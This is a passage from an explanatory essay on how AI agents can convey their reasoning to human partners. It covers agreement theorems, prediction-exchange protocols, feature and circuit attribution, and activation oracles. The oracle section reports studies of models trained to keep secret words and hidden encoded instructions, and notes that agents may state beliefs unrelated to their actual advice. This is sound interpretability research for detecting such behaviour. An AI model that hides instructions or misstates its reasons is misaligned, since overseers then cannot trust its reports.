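Adding up the pieces gives Pr(*A* and *P*) = *q*₁ · Pr(*P*). The same sum over the second person's possible observations gives Pr(*A* and *P*) = *q*₂ · Pr(*P*), so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

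Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out from the number alone what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

One announcement each may not be enough if neither person knows how often the other tossed the coin. Someone who got three heads and a tail arrives at 2/3, as does someone who got a single head. If the first person got three heads and a tail and the other tossed once and got tails, the five tosses together give heads a probability of 4/7, but anyone who assumed one toss each would infer 1/2 from the announcements "2/3" and "1/3". Aumann's theorem implies that if the two keep announcing revised numbers, they will end up with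 equal ones.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each person could have made only finitely many different observations. They also showed that, for any number *n*, two people can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at the next.

Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long the conversation has to be. For two people to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a number of messages of order

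1 / (*δε*²)

is enough. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05 that is 2,000, up to a constant factor, and each message can be as short as two bits. The surprising part is that the bound doesn't depend on how much the two people know. An agent with six hours of logs needs no more messages to reach agreement than an agent with six minutes of them.

Much of this depends on the common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a worst-case bound of order *N*²*D* messages for *N* parties who have to build a common prior first, where *D* is the number of possible states of the task. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and thirty give more than a billion, so the amount there is to know matters again when parties start from different assumptions. Computation is another obstacle. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate the conversation,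 but the time his procedure needs grows exponentially in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶), and he calls it impractical.

### Two coins

Partners can also agree without being right. Suppose Ada and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins landed differently.

| Ada's coin | Ben's coin | Do they differ? | Ada's probability | Ben's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | Heads | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
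| Heads | Tails | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | Heads | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails | Tails | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both say 1/2 whatever they saw, so they agree at once and neither learns anything, even though their number is perfectly calibrated. If they pooled their observations, they would know the answer for certain.

The same thing could happen before the migration. Suppose the backup is in one of two formats, and the recovery tool can read only one of them. The agent has seen the format but not the tool, and the partner installed the tool but hasn't seen the format. Each puts the chance of a successful recovery at 50%, and repeatedly exchanging that figure won't help. If the agent shares one supporting belief, which format the backup is in, the partner will know whether the recovery will work. The agent doesn't have to supply any reasoning, because the partner can tell whether the tool reads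 that format.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use the two-coin case to work out when agreement can be trusted. They call two pieces of evidence substitutes if each reduces the expected squared error of an estimate less for someone who already has the other, and complements if each reduces it more. In the coin case, learning Ada's result doesn't reduce the error for someone who knows nothing, but reduces it by 1/4 for someone who knows Ben's result, so the results are complements. They proved that if the evidence meets a strong form of the substitutes condition, one that holds at every stage of a conversation, then two parties who approximately agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know.

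Whether the condition holds depends on the question as well as the evidence. If Ada and Ben ask how many of the coins landed heads, then Ada, having seen heads, expects 1.5. Ben hears "1.5", infers that she saw heads, and knows the total. One exchange of estimates is now enough, even though the tosses are the same as before. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) makes the general point that the same two signals can be substitutes for one decision and complements for another. For instance, the share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for a trader deciding whether to buy a fund that tracks the sector. An agent therefore can't assume that its partner always needs only verdicts, because that depends on what the partner is asking.

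Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that cases like the two coins are rare in a technical sense. With probability 1, a single exchange of exact posteriors leads to the answer that pooled information would give. For example, if each coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ada says 49% after seeing heads and 51% after seeing tails. Ben can then work out what she saw, but only if she reports the exact figure and he knows how to decode it. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% in both cases and Ben learns nothing about her coin. People and AI agents do round their probabilities, so the result is of little help in practice.

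### Protocols that exchange only predictions

The classical theorems assume perfectly rational parties with a common prior, and neither doctors nor neural networks fit that description. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a form of calibration. In its setting, a doctor and a predictive model exchange predictions about one patient after another. The model gives a probability, the doctor responds with another, and they continue until the two numbers are within *ε* of each other. The outcome is revealed only after this exchange ends.

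Each side has to be calibrated given what the other has just said. Among all the patients for whom the doctor said 40% and the model then replied 70%, about 70% should turn out to have the disease. Collina and colleagues call this conversation calibration, and give an efficient way to add it to any existing model. If both sides have it, over a long enough series of patients they agree within 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds on all but a fraction *δ* of them. This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require a common prior. Their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either side's initial predictions. The theorem assumes that both sides are calibrated in this way, and whether real doctors are is an empirical question.

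Another version of the protocol doesn't need numbers from the doctor. Each side names the treatment it thinks best, and they stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The bound is 1/(*εδ*) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are. For *ε* = *δ* = 0.1, this means 100 rounds instead of 1,000. Both are worst-case figures, but few doctors would complete even 10 rounds.

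Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, proved how good the final prediction is compared with what the two parties could achieve by pooling their data, which the earlier results don't establish. The parties again see different features of each case and exchange only predictions. Over a long series of cases, their final predictions are on average at least as accurate as those of the best linear predictor that uses both parties' features. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The conversation is necessary because, in some settings, no way of combining the parties' opening predictions would do as well. Collina, Gupta and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to explanations, which had given mixed results in experiments on people working with AI.

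This seems to conflict with the two coins, where exchanging predictions achieves nothing. To see why it doesn't, write *a* = 1 if Ada's coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails, and define *b* in the same way for Ben's. A linear predictor of whether the coins differ has the form

*c*₀ + *c*₁*a* + *c*₂*b*.

The coins differ half of the time when *a* = 0 and half of the time when *a* = 1, so *a* alone doesn't help and its best weight is 0. The same goes for *b*. The best linear predictor is therefore the constant 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4, and Ada and Ben match it by saying 1/2. The guarantee holds, but it sets a very low standard. The formula *a* + *b* − 2*ab* would get every case right, but it isn't linear because it contains the product *ab*.

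Collina, Gupta and colleagues extend their guarantee to other kinds of predictor that meet a weak learning condition. The condition requires that whenever a predictor using both parties' features beats a constant guess, at least one party can beat a constant guess alone, if only slightly. The coins violate this condition once products are allowed, because neither Ada nor Ben can do better than 1/2 alone. Collina, Gupta and colleagues also prove that every argument of this type needs the condition.

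Much of the evidence in open-ended work probably combines more like a product than a sum. The age of the backup matters only if the migration fails and nothing else can restore the changed table. If the agent knows one of these facts and its partner knows another, neither fact may look alarming alone. The protocols also learn from a long series of similar cases with known outcomes, but a company may migrate this database only once. The 2025 paper offers a version of the guarantee for single cases, but it again assumes perfectly rational parties with a common and correct prior.

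### Shared facts and unshared computation

In the two-coin case, both parties could do the reasoning and lacked only facts. Parties can also have the facts but lack the reasoning. Suppose the agent and its partner want to know whether 8051 is prime. They have all the same facts, since the number is in front of both of them. The perfectly rational parties of Aumann's theorem would already know the answer, because they know every consequence of what they know.

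The agent could say that it is 99% sure that 8051 isn't prime. It could also say that 8051 = 83 × 97, which the partner can confirm with one multiplication. The partner doesn't have to know how the agent found the factors, because that doesn't affect whether the equation is true. The agent may have tried every prime in turn and failed 22 times before it reached 83, or noticed that 8051 is 90² − 7², or read the answer somewhere.

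Some conclusions have no such short proof in elementary arithmetic, so the partner needs an argument with many steps. To show by division that 8053 is prime, for example, the agent would have to show that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it. The agent would also have to explain why it can stop there, which is that if 8053 were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be less than its square root, about 89.7.

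The same asymmetry occurs in planning. A single shorter route proves that the robot's route through the twelve rooms is not the best, but proving that it is the best requires accounting for every other route. It is often easier to support the claim that a plan will work than the claim that no better plan exists. An agent that advises its partner to postpone a migration may be making the harder kind of claim, that there is no safe way to go ahead tonight. A partner who doubts this can still shorten the discussion by proposing a specific way, such as making a new backup first.

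### Sharing only the beliefs that change the plan

If supporting beliefs are often the right thing to hand over, the agent still has to choose among them. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built an assistant that makes this choice while it works, without waiting for a question. The name stands for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment. The assistant keeps a set of guesses about what the person believes and wants. For each thing it knows, such as where the plates are, it predicts what the person would do with and without that information. The score for sharing a fact *s* is

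KL(*π*ᴴ after hearing *s* ‖ *π*ᴴ before) − *C*.

Here *π*ᴴ is the person's predicted plan, given as probabilities of actions, and *C* is the penalty for speaking. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the plates are in one of four cupboards, and the person is equally likely to open any of them. Once told which cupboard it is, the person will certainly open it, so the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. If *C* is 0.5, sharing this fact scores 0.89. Sharing a fact that leaves the plan unchanged scores −0.5. Silence scores 0, so the assistant says where the plates are and doesn't mention the other fact. It uses the same calculation to decide when to ask the person for information that would change its own plan.

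Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with simulated partners. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks in separate rooms had to finish their dishes at the same time so that nothing went cold. Pairs with GOMA finished 45% faster than a cook working alone. They also had the lowest total penalty for steps, messages and cold food, at 58. Pairs that never communicated scored 65, which was better than the 72 for pairs in which the assistant reported every completed subtask and regularly asked about progress. In VirtualHome, a household simulator in which the partners had to find and move objects, the speed-up over working alone was 56%. A language-model assistant built with a 2023 method talked only about objects for its own part of the task, even when it had seen things its partner was looking for.

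Twelve people then did the household tasks with each type of assistant. They were fastest with GOMA and also rated it highest. Another assistant told people at random about objects whose location they didn't know. In the simulations this had helped a little, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With real people it was no better than silence, because they stopped paying attention to it. This is evidence against having an agent share everything to be safe, although twelve people are a small sample.

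The experiments show that sharing relevant beliefs works better than sharing irrelevant ones or none, but they don't compare beliefs with reasons, because no assistant gave reasons for what it did. Finding a plate also involves no inference that a person might struggle with. The score measures how much the person's plan changes, not whether it improves, so an assistant that is wrong about the plates will readily share its mistake. The set of possible goals was fixed in advance, and the beliefs were all about the state of objects, though Ying and colleagues hope to extend the method to other kinds of belief. Like model reconciliation, GOMA selects the relevant facts by itself, but from a list that its designers supplied.

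### When each of the four is enough

These models make it possible to say when each of the four things that an agent could hand over is enough.

| What the agent hands over | When it is enough | A case in which it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict with a confidence | The figure is calibrated, and the partner either has nothing to add or holds evidence that is a substitute for the agent's | The two coins |
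| Supporting beliefs | The partner lacks facts, can work out what follows from them, and the agent can tell which facts are missing | The route through twelve rooms |
| Argument | The partner can check steps that they could not have found | Predicting what the agent will advise next month |
| Process record | The partner has to predict or repair the agent, and the record is faithful and readable | A decision that is due before anyone could read it |

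A partner who only follows the agent's advice needs less information than one who contributes knowledge. Exchanging only conclusions works badly when each side has relevant knowledge that the other lacks, which is also when working together can help most. Sharing supporting beliefs solves that problem with little communication, as long as the agent picks the right ones. If the agent can't tell which facts its partner lacks, an argument has the advantage of listing the facts it depends on, so the partner can spot a false one without being asked about it.

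None of these models requires a process record to settle a joint decision. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues treat explanations of the planning algorithm as meant for algorithm designers, while users need explanations in terms of the task. But a planner's choices follow from its model by construction, so facts about the model also explain why it acted. This may not hold for an agent built on a language model, because the agent may state beliefs that played no part in producing its advice.

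## Tests of explanation methods when the chosen context changes

Researchers can trace an output back through the network that produced it instead of relying on the beliefs an agent states. Tracing methods compare what happened with an alternative that didn't happen, and a person usually chooses the alternative. Researchers have tested how much that choice matters by varying it while leaving the network unchanged.

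### Baselines in feature attribution

To score one part of an input, a feature attribution method has to replace it with something from a reference input, called the baseline.

A toy version of the migration advice shows how the baseline affects the scores. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the backup is old and 0 if it is fresh, and let *x*₂ be 1 if a table has changed since the backup and 0 if it hasn't. The agent advises postponing only when both are 1, so that *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂ equals 1. Tonight both are 1.

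A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the formula for the score of input *i*:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*) ]

*n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *R* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. In the toy example, *v*(*R*) is the output when the inputs in *R* have their real values and the others have their baseline values. The last bracket is the difference *i* makes to the output once the inputs in *R* have their real values. The fraction weights these differences so that every order of switching the inputs from baseline to real values counts equally.

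Two inputs can be switched on in only two orders. Under the baseline (0, 0), switching on *x*₁ first leaves the output at 0, and switching it on second raises the output to 1. *x*₁ gets the average of these changes, 1/2, and *x*₂ gets 1/2 in the same way. Under the baseline (0, 1), *x*₂ already has its real value, so *x*₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order and gets all the credit, leaving none for *x*₂.

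Both answers are correct. The baseline (0, 0) compares tonight with a night when the backup was fresh and nothing had changed. The baseline (0, 1) could be last week's migration, when the table had changed but the backup was fresh. A baseline is a contrast case written as numbers, so a partner who asks why the agent let last week's migration go ahead has in effect chosen (0, 1).

The scores also depend on how many inputs the method changes at a time. Suppose another agent postpones if either fact holds, so *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂. The table gives the scores of *x*₁ and *x*₂ for both agents.

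| Comparison | Agent that needs both facts | Agent that needs either fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch on one fact by itself | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Switch off one fact and keep the other | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0), both agents have the same Shapley values. But if a partner makes a fresh backup, only the agent that needs both facts will change its advice. A partner who saw only these values couldn't tell which agent they were working with.

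Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in text. A language model can conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie from two sentences, one comparing Alice with Bob and one comparing Bob with Charlie. Neither sentence has much effect by itself, so a method that tests each sentence alone misses both. If two sentences each give the release date of a television series, removing either one changes little, so a method that removes sentences one at a time also misses both. Shapley values avoid these two failures but take a lot of computation. Twelve log lines have 4,096 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so researchers estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which the lines can be added.

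For text, it isn't obvious what "absent" should mean. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compare methods that define it differently. Some replace a sentence with the end-of-text marker. Another replaces it with words that a second language model predicts, so that the input still looks natural. The user of a finished tool sees the scores but may never learn which replacement it used.

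### How researchers find a circuit

A language model contains many small components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and other blocks process each position separately. Each component uses the output of earlier ones, so a circuit consists of connections as well as components. Finding a circuit requires at least five choices, which the table shows for the best-studied example, a circuit in the 2019 model GPT-2.

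| Choice | In the GPT-2 example |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary" |
| Prompt set | Fifteen sentence templates, filled with many different names |
| Corrupted prompt | The same templates with three different names, so that no name is the right answer |
| Metric | How much more strongly the network favours "Mary" than "John" |
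| Ablation | Replace activations outside the circuit with their average over corrupted prompts |

The basic experiment takes three runs. Researchers run the network on the normal prompt and store its activations, then run it on the corrupted prompt. In the third run, they replace the activation of one component or connection with its value from the other prompt and measure how much the metric changes. An automated method called ACDC repeats this for every connection and deletes those whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold, which researchers must also choose. To check the resulting circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the full network.

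In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warned early that the results of this check depend heavily on how it is set up. The researchers who found the GPT-2 circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the network's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit while varying whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they inserted averages or activations from one corrupted prompt, and whether they did so at every word. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full network did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it preferred "John". The scores also differed greatly depending on whether they averaged before or after calculating the percentages. Miller and colleagues also compared the set-ups of seven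 earlier studies and found no two alike.

This sensitivity arises partly because the methods address different questions. Setting a component's activations to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with an average over similar prompts keeps that information and removes only what distinguishes one name from another. A circuit found with zeros therefore helps to explain why the network produced a name at all, while one found with averages explains why it produced "Mary" rather than "John".

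Miller and colleagues confirmed this with tiny networks compiled from known programs, so they knew how each network worked. One network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same in the normal and corrupted inputs. Swapping activations between the two inputs therefore can't reveal that connection, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Three search algorithms had seemed to fail on such networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits with the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

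### Changing the data, the wording and the scoring

Some of the variation occurs even when the question stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks: the names task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. They drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

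The average overlap was 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. New prompts from the same generator gave an overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, so the averages cover different tasks, which may explain the odd result that rewording the prompts mattered less than resampling them. The resampled circuits also gave a different answer from the full network on 44% of prompts.

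Part of the instability comes from the networks themselves. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most researchers use increased this variation, often to more than the average effect.

They then kept the data fixed and changed the settings of the search. In one comparison on the years task, they changed how the method combined scores from different prompts and what it inserted in place of an ablated activation. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and the other gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), although they disagreed with the full network about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Overlap was as low as 0.071 on the names task, but that is weaker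 evidence because every circuit found there disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of prompts.

Better methods can reduce the effect of resampling. The usual approximation moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one and adds up the effects, giving every step equal weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weighted each step by how far the activation moved. In tests on four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with the usual method, and often more.

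Wording was a harder problem. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different sentence templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. This is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, since a circuit averaged over many prompts can stay stable even if individual prompts use different circuits.

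Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express the task in countless ways. They also took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and tried to use it to promote them on another, but the network moved towards singular verbs instead.

The rule for comparing circuits can by itself make two networks appear to share a mechanism. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They asked whether an ordinary network used the same attention heads as one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. Comparing the ten top-scoring heads in each network gave an average overlap of 0.666 over 16 matched cases, but this figure depended on how ties were broken. Many heads had equal scores,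 and the software chose among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

The list of top heads was an artefact of the scoring, but other findings in the same experiment held up. Some proofs combine several logical rules, and their circuits contained components that were missing from the circuits for the individual rules. These extra components contributed to combining rules. When Sheng and Fu removed them from the sparse network, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% on every task to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

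### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The input is a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", and the network has to continue with "D". They made versions of the task with rarer and more common words, and used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

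The circuits looked different, with an average overlap in the largest model of 0.385 between two circuits found for words of the same frequency and 0.366 between circuits for different frequencies. Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared at only one frequency and added them to a core that all the circuits shared. This improved accuracy on the words for which the search had found the connections, and the gain on other words was 81% to 97% as large, depending on the model. Specialised connections would have helped mainly with the words for which they were found.

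Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words. Models with at least 160 million parameters then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Both results suggest that the circuits were interchangeable parts of one copying mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks in which a cue decided whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. The tests found two mechanisms in those networks.

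In the largest model, circuits found for rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits found for common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. They also found that a popular way of scoring circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, could raise the accuracy of the same core by up to 85 percentage points.

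These results don't refute those of Wu and colleagues. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the sequence's structure, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the sentence itself and found a circuit that had the wrong effect on another prompt. Low overlap alone can't show whether two mechanisms are different, so researchers have to test each circuit on the other's prompts.

"The network repeated the word that followed last time" holds for all 75 circuits, while a list of connections may hold for only one. The coarser description is also the one a partner could use. But Makou and colleagues knew the task before they started, and someone explaining an agent's advice often doesn't know the agent's task in advance.

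### Tracing an output back through generated text

Context attribution aims to identify which passages of the text given to a language model, rather than which components of its network, led to a particular output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 with a method called ContextCite. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method leaves out random selections of the passages, measures how probable the original output remains each time, and fits a linear formula with one weight per passage. A person still chooses the size of the passages and the output to explain.

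A model that writes at length also builds on its own earlier text. Suppose the agent reads a log line, writes a note that the backup is two days old, and later advises postponing. The log line and an early instruction from the partner influence both the note and the advice. The table gives invented figures for each one's share of that influence.

| Text the agent wrote | Share from the log line | Share from the instruction | Share from the note |
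| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The note | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| The advice | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Many attribution methods count only the original material's direct influence on the advice. They would ignore the note and rank the instruction (0.2) above the log line (0.1). But most of the note came from the log line. Tracing the note back to its sources gives the log line 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the instruction 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27, which reverses the ranking.

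Walker and Ewetz built a method called CAGE that makes this calculation for a whole text. It scores each generated sentence against everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If **A** is the table of direct shares and **I** the identity matrix, the total shares are

**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹,

where each higher power adds the routes that pass through one more intermediate sentence.

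They tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added, using four models and five ways of calculating the direct shares. A sentence needed for the answer counted as covered if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more of these sentences than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%, but the best combination still covered only 64% of the necessary sentences on average. The answer key also reflects another choice, to treat every necessary sentence as deserving roughly equal credit.

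In a separate test, Walker and Ewetz deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and measured how quickly the original answer became improbable. CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 80 comparisons they report for word problems, fact retrieval and multi-step questions, by an average of 11% to 16%.

CAGE takes more computation than scoring only the sentence that needs explaining, because it has to score every earlier sentence too. It also loses all evidence that counted against the output. If a log entry about a working replica made the agent less likely to advise postponing, its direct influence on the advice would be negative and CAGE would set it to zero, even though a partner who wants to migrate tonight may need to know about the replica. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative values made the explanations less faithful, because the signs flip and cancel as the values pass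 through the graph.

*Tokengeist* (2026) extends the idea to conversations in which a model also uses tools, the kind of record an agent produces. Its test set contains 3,970 passages to explain, from 685 conversations, with chains of influence up to 17 steps long. Methods that processed the whole conversation in one pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while tracing back turn by turn found 82% to 94%.

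*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how the probability of each unit in a reasoning trace depends on earlier units, but the user must first decide how to divide the trace. Its scores were more faithful than those of alternative methods on five datasets and four models. By default, the method leaves out one unit at a time, so if either of two units would have been enough to support a later one, both could score close to zero.

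### Letting the user choose what to explain

*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader make one of these choices. Most systems that cite sources attach them to whole sentences, but a reader may doubt only one claim in a sentence. In LAQuer, readers highlight the words they doubt. The system rewrites those words as a statement that makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", and then looks for the shortest source passages that support it.

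For summaries of several news articles, LAQuer cut the text a reader would have to search from an average of 1,682 words without citations to 32, not counting words like "the" and "of". But an automatic check found that the full articles supported 84.5% of the rewritten statements, while LAQuer's short passages supported only 49.7%. When Hirsch and colleagues judged a small sample themselves, the drop was larger, from 91.5% to 39%. For long answers to questions, the automatic score fell much less, from 71% to 65.4%.

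Many of the failures came from missing background. In a summary about the confirmation of a Supreme Court nominee, the system found the passage listing the issues but not the one that mentioned the Supreme Court. By highlighting a few words, the reader had shown which claim to explain, but not how much of the background they already knew. Someone who had followed the hearings might have found the short passage sufficient.

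Each query also requires further calls to a language model. Selecting the source passages before writing made the later queries about ten times shorter but lengthened the prompts for writing by 90%. In the main experiments, Hirsch and colleagues had a language model split the text into separate facts and treated each fact as a highlight, rather than having real readers highlight the text. This tests whether the system can answer a chosen question, but not whether readers choose useful questions.

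### Why a fixed prompt set suits a six-hour task badly

The circuit experiments all used short prompts with a narrow range of right answers. Each prompt in the copying task was 21 tokens long. Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of processor time to find the circuits, in models that are tiny by current standards. Méloux and colleagues note that circuits for open-ended text might behave differently, but they did not test any.

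The main obstacle, more than cost, is deciding what counts as the same task. A prompt set works because researchers can write a thousand sentences that pose the same problem with different names. After six hours overnight on one company's database, the agent has faced its problem only once. To build a set around that night, somebody would have to invent other nights and decide beforehand which details of the real one didn't matter. But the partner usually wants the explanation to reveal which details mattered. If two ways of phrasing a verb exercise can activate almost entirely different circuits, we may learn little about the real night from invented ones.

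Researchers who use a corrupted prompt must also decide whether to keep the text that followed the line they changed. Suppose they change the date in the backup log from two days ago to this morning. If they keep the rest of the transcript and measure how probable the original advice remains, the probability may hardly change, because the transcript still contains the agent's note that the backup is two days old. The log line will then look unimportant. If they instead let the agent start again from the altered line, it might run other commands, read other files and end up discussing something else, leaving no matching sentence to compare. Tracing influence through the note, as CAGE does, estimates the effect of the log line without a new run, but it assumes that influence passes from sentence to sentence in fixed proportions.

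Starting again would suit an engineer who wants to know how the agent behaves when backups are fresh. The partner who has to decide tonight may care only whether a new backup would change the advice from here on. No experiment on the network can determine which explanation the person asking needs. A highlight like those in LAQuer would identify the sentence to be explained, but not the alternative to compare it with.

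## Methods that find the context themselves, and how they score

A partner who asks about an agent's advice usually has no corrupted prompt or prompt set to offer, and some newer methods need neither. They use one language model to describe another's activations in words, so the description itself can indicate what mattered. Other methods have the agent infer what its listener needs to hear. All of these methods leave the user with fewer of the choices that make up the explanation context, but many of those choices are still made elsewhere, often when the tool is trained.

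### Asking a question about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces an activation for every token. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take activations from the model under study and insert them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If **v** is an activation from the model under study and **h** is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the oracle continues its computation with

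**h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the inserted activation always has the same length as the one it is added to. The oracle's input doesn't include the text that produced **v**.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions the model was following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation. A harder task was to report something that appeared nowhere in the text. In one such test, 20 models had each been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. In another test, models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored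 59% against 52%.

Oracles still fail to recover much of what a model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as that person's favourite food or sport, while the models got over 80% right when asked directly. The oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

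An oracle needs no corrupted prompt, but someone has to write the question and choose the layer and tokens. For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. They gave the oracle every token of the text, but found that a single token worked better for the secret words.

In the migration case, a partner who asks an oracle whether the agent believes the backup is old has already guessed what is relevant. Karvonen and colleagues instead tried a vague question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", on models that had received extra training on material such as risky financial advice. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after that training, and an AI investigator used the oracle's answers to guess what had changed. The investigator typically identified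 the subject of the extra training, and did about as well as it did with a tool that needed tuning for each task.

### Describing an activation without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with the question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, AV, receives one activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor, AR, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

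*L* = E [ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ],

where the average E runs over activations *h* from a large collection of text and over the descriptions *z* that the verbaliser might write for each. Anthropic, in *Natural language autoencoders*, gives the reason for this indirect test. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no answer key for the description, but anyone can measure how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

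The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E [ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders in the main experiments reached 0.6 to 0.8.

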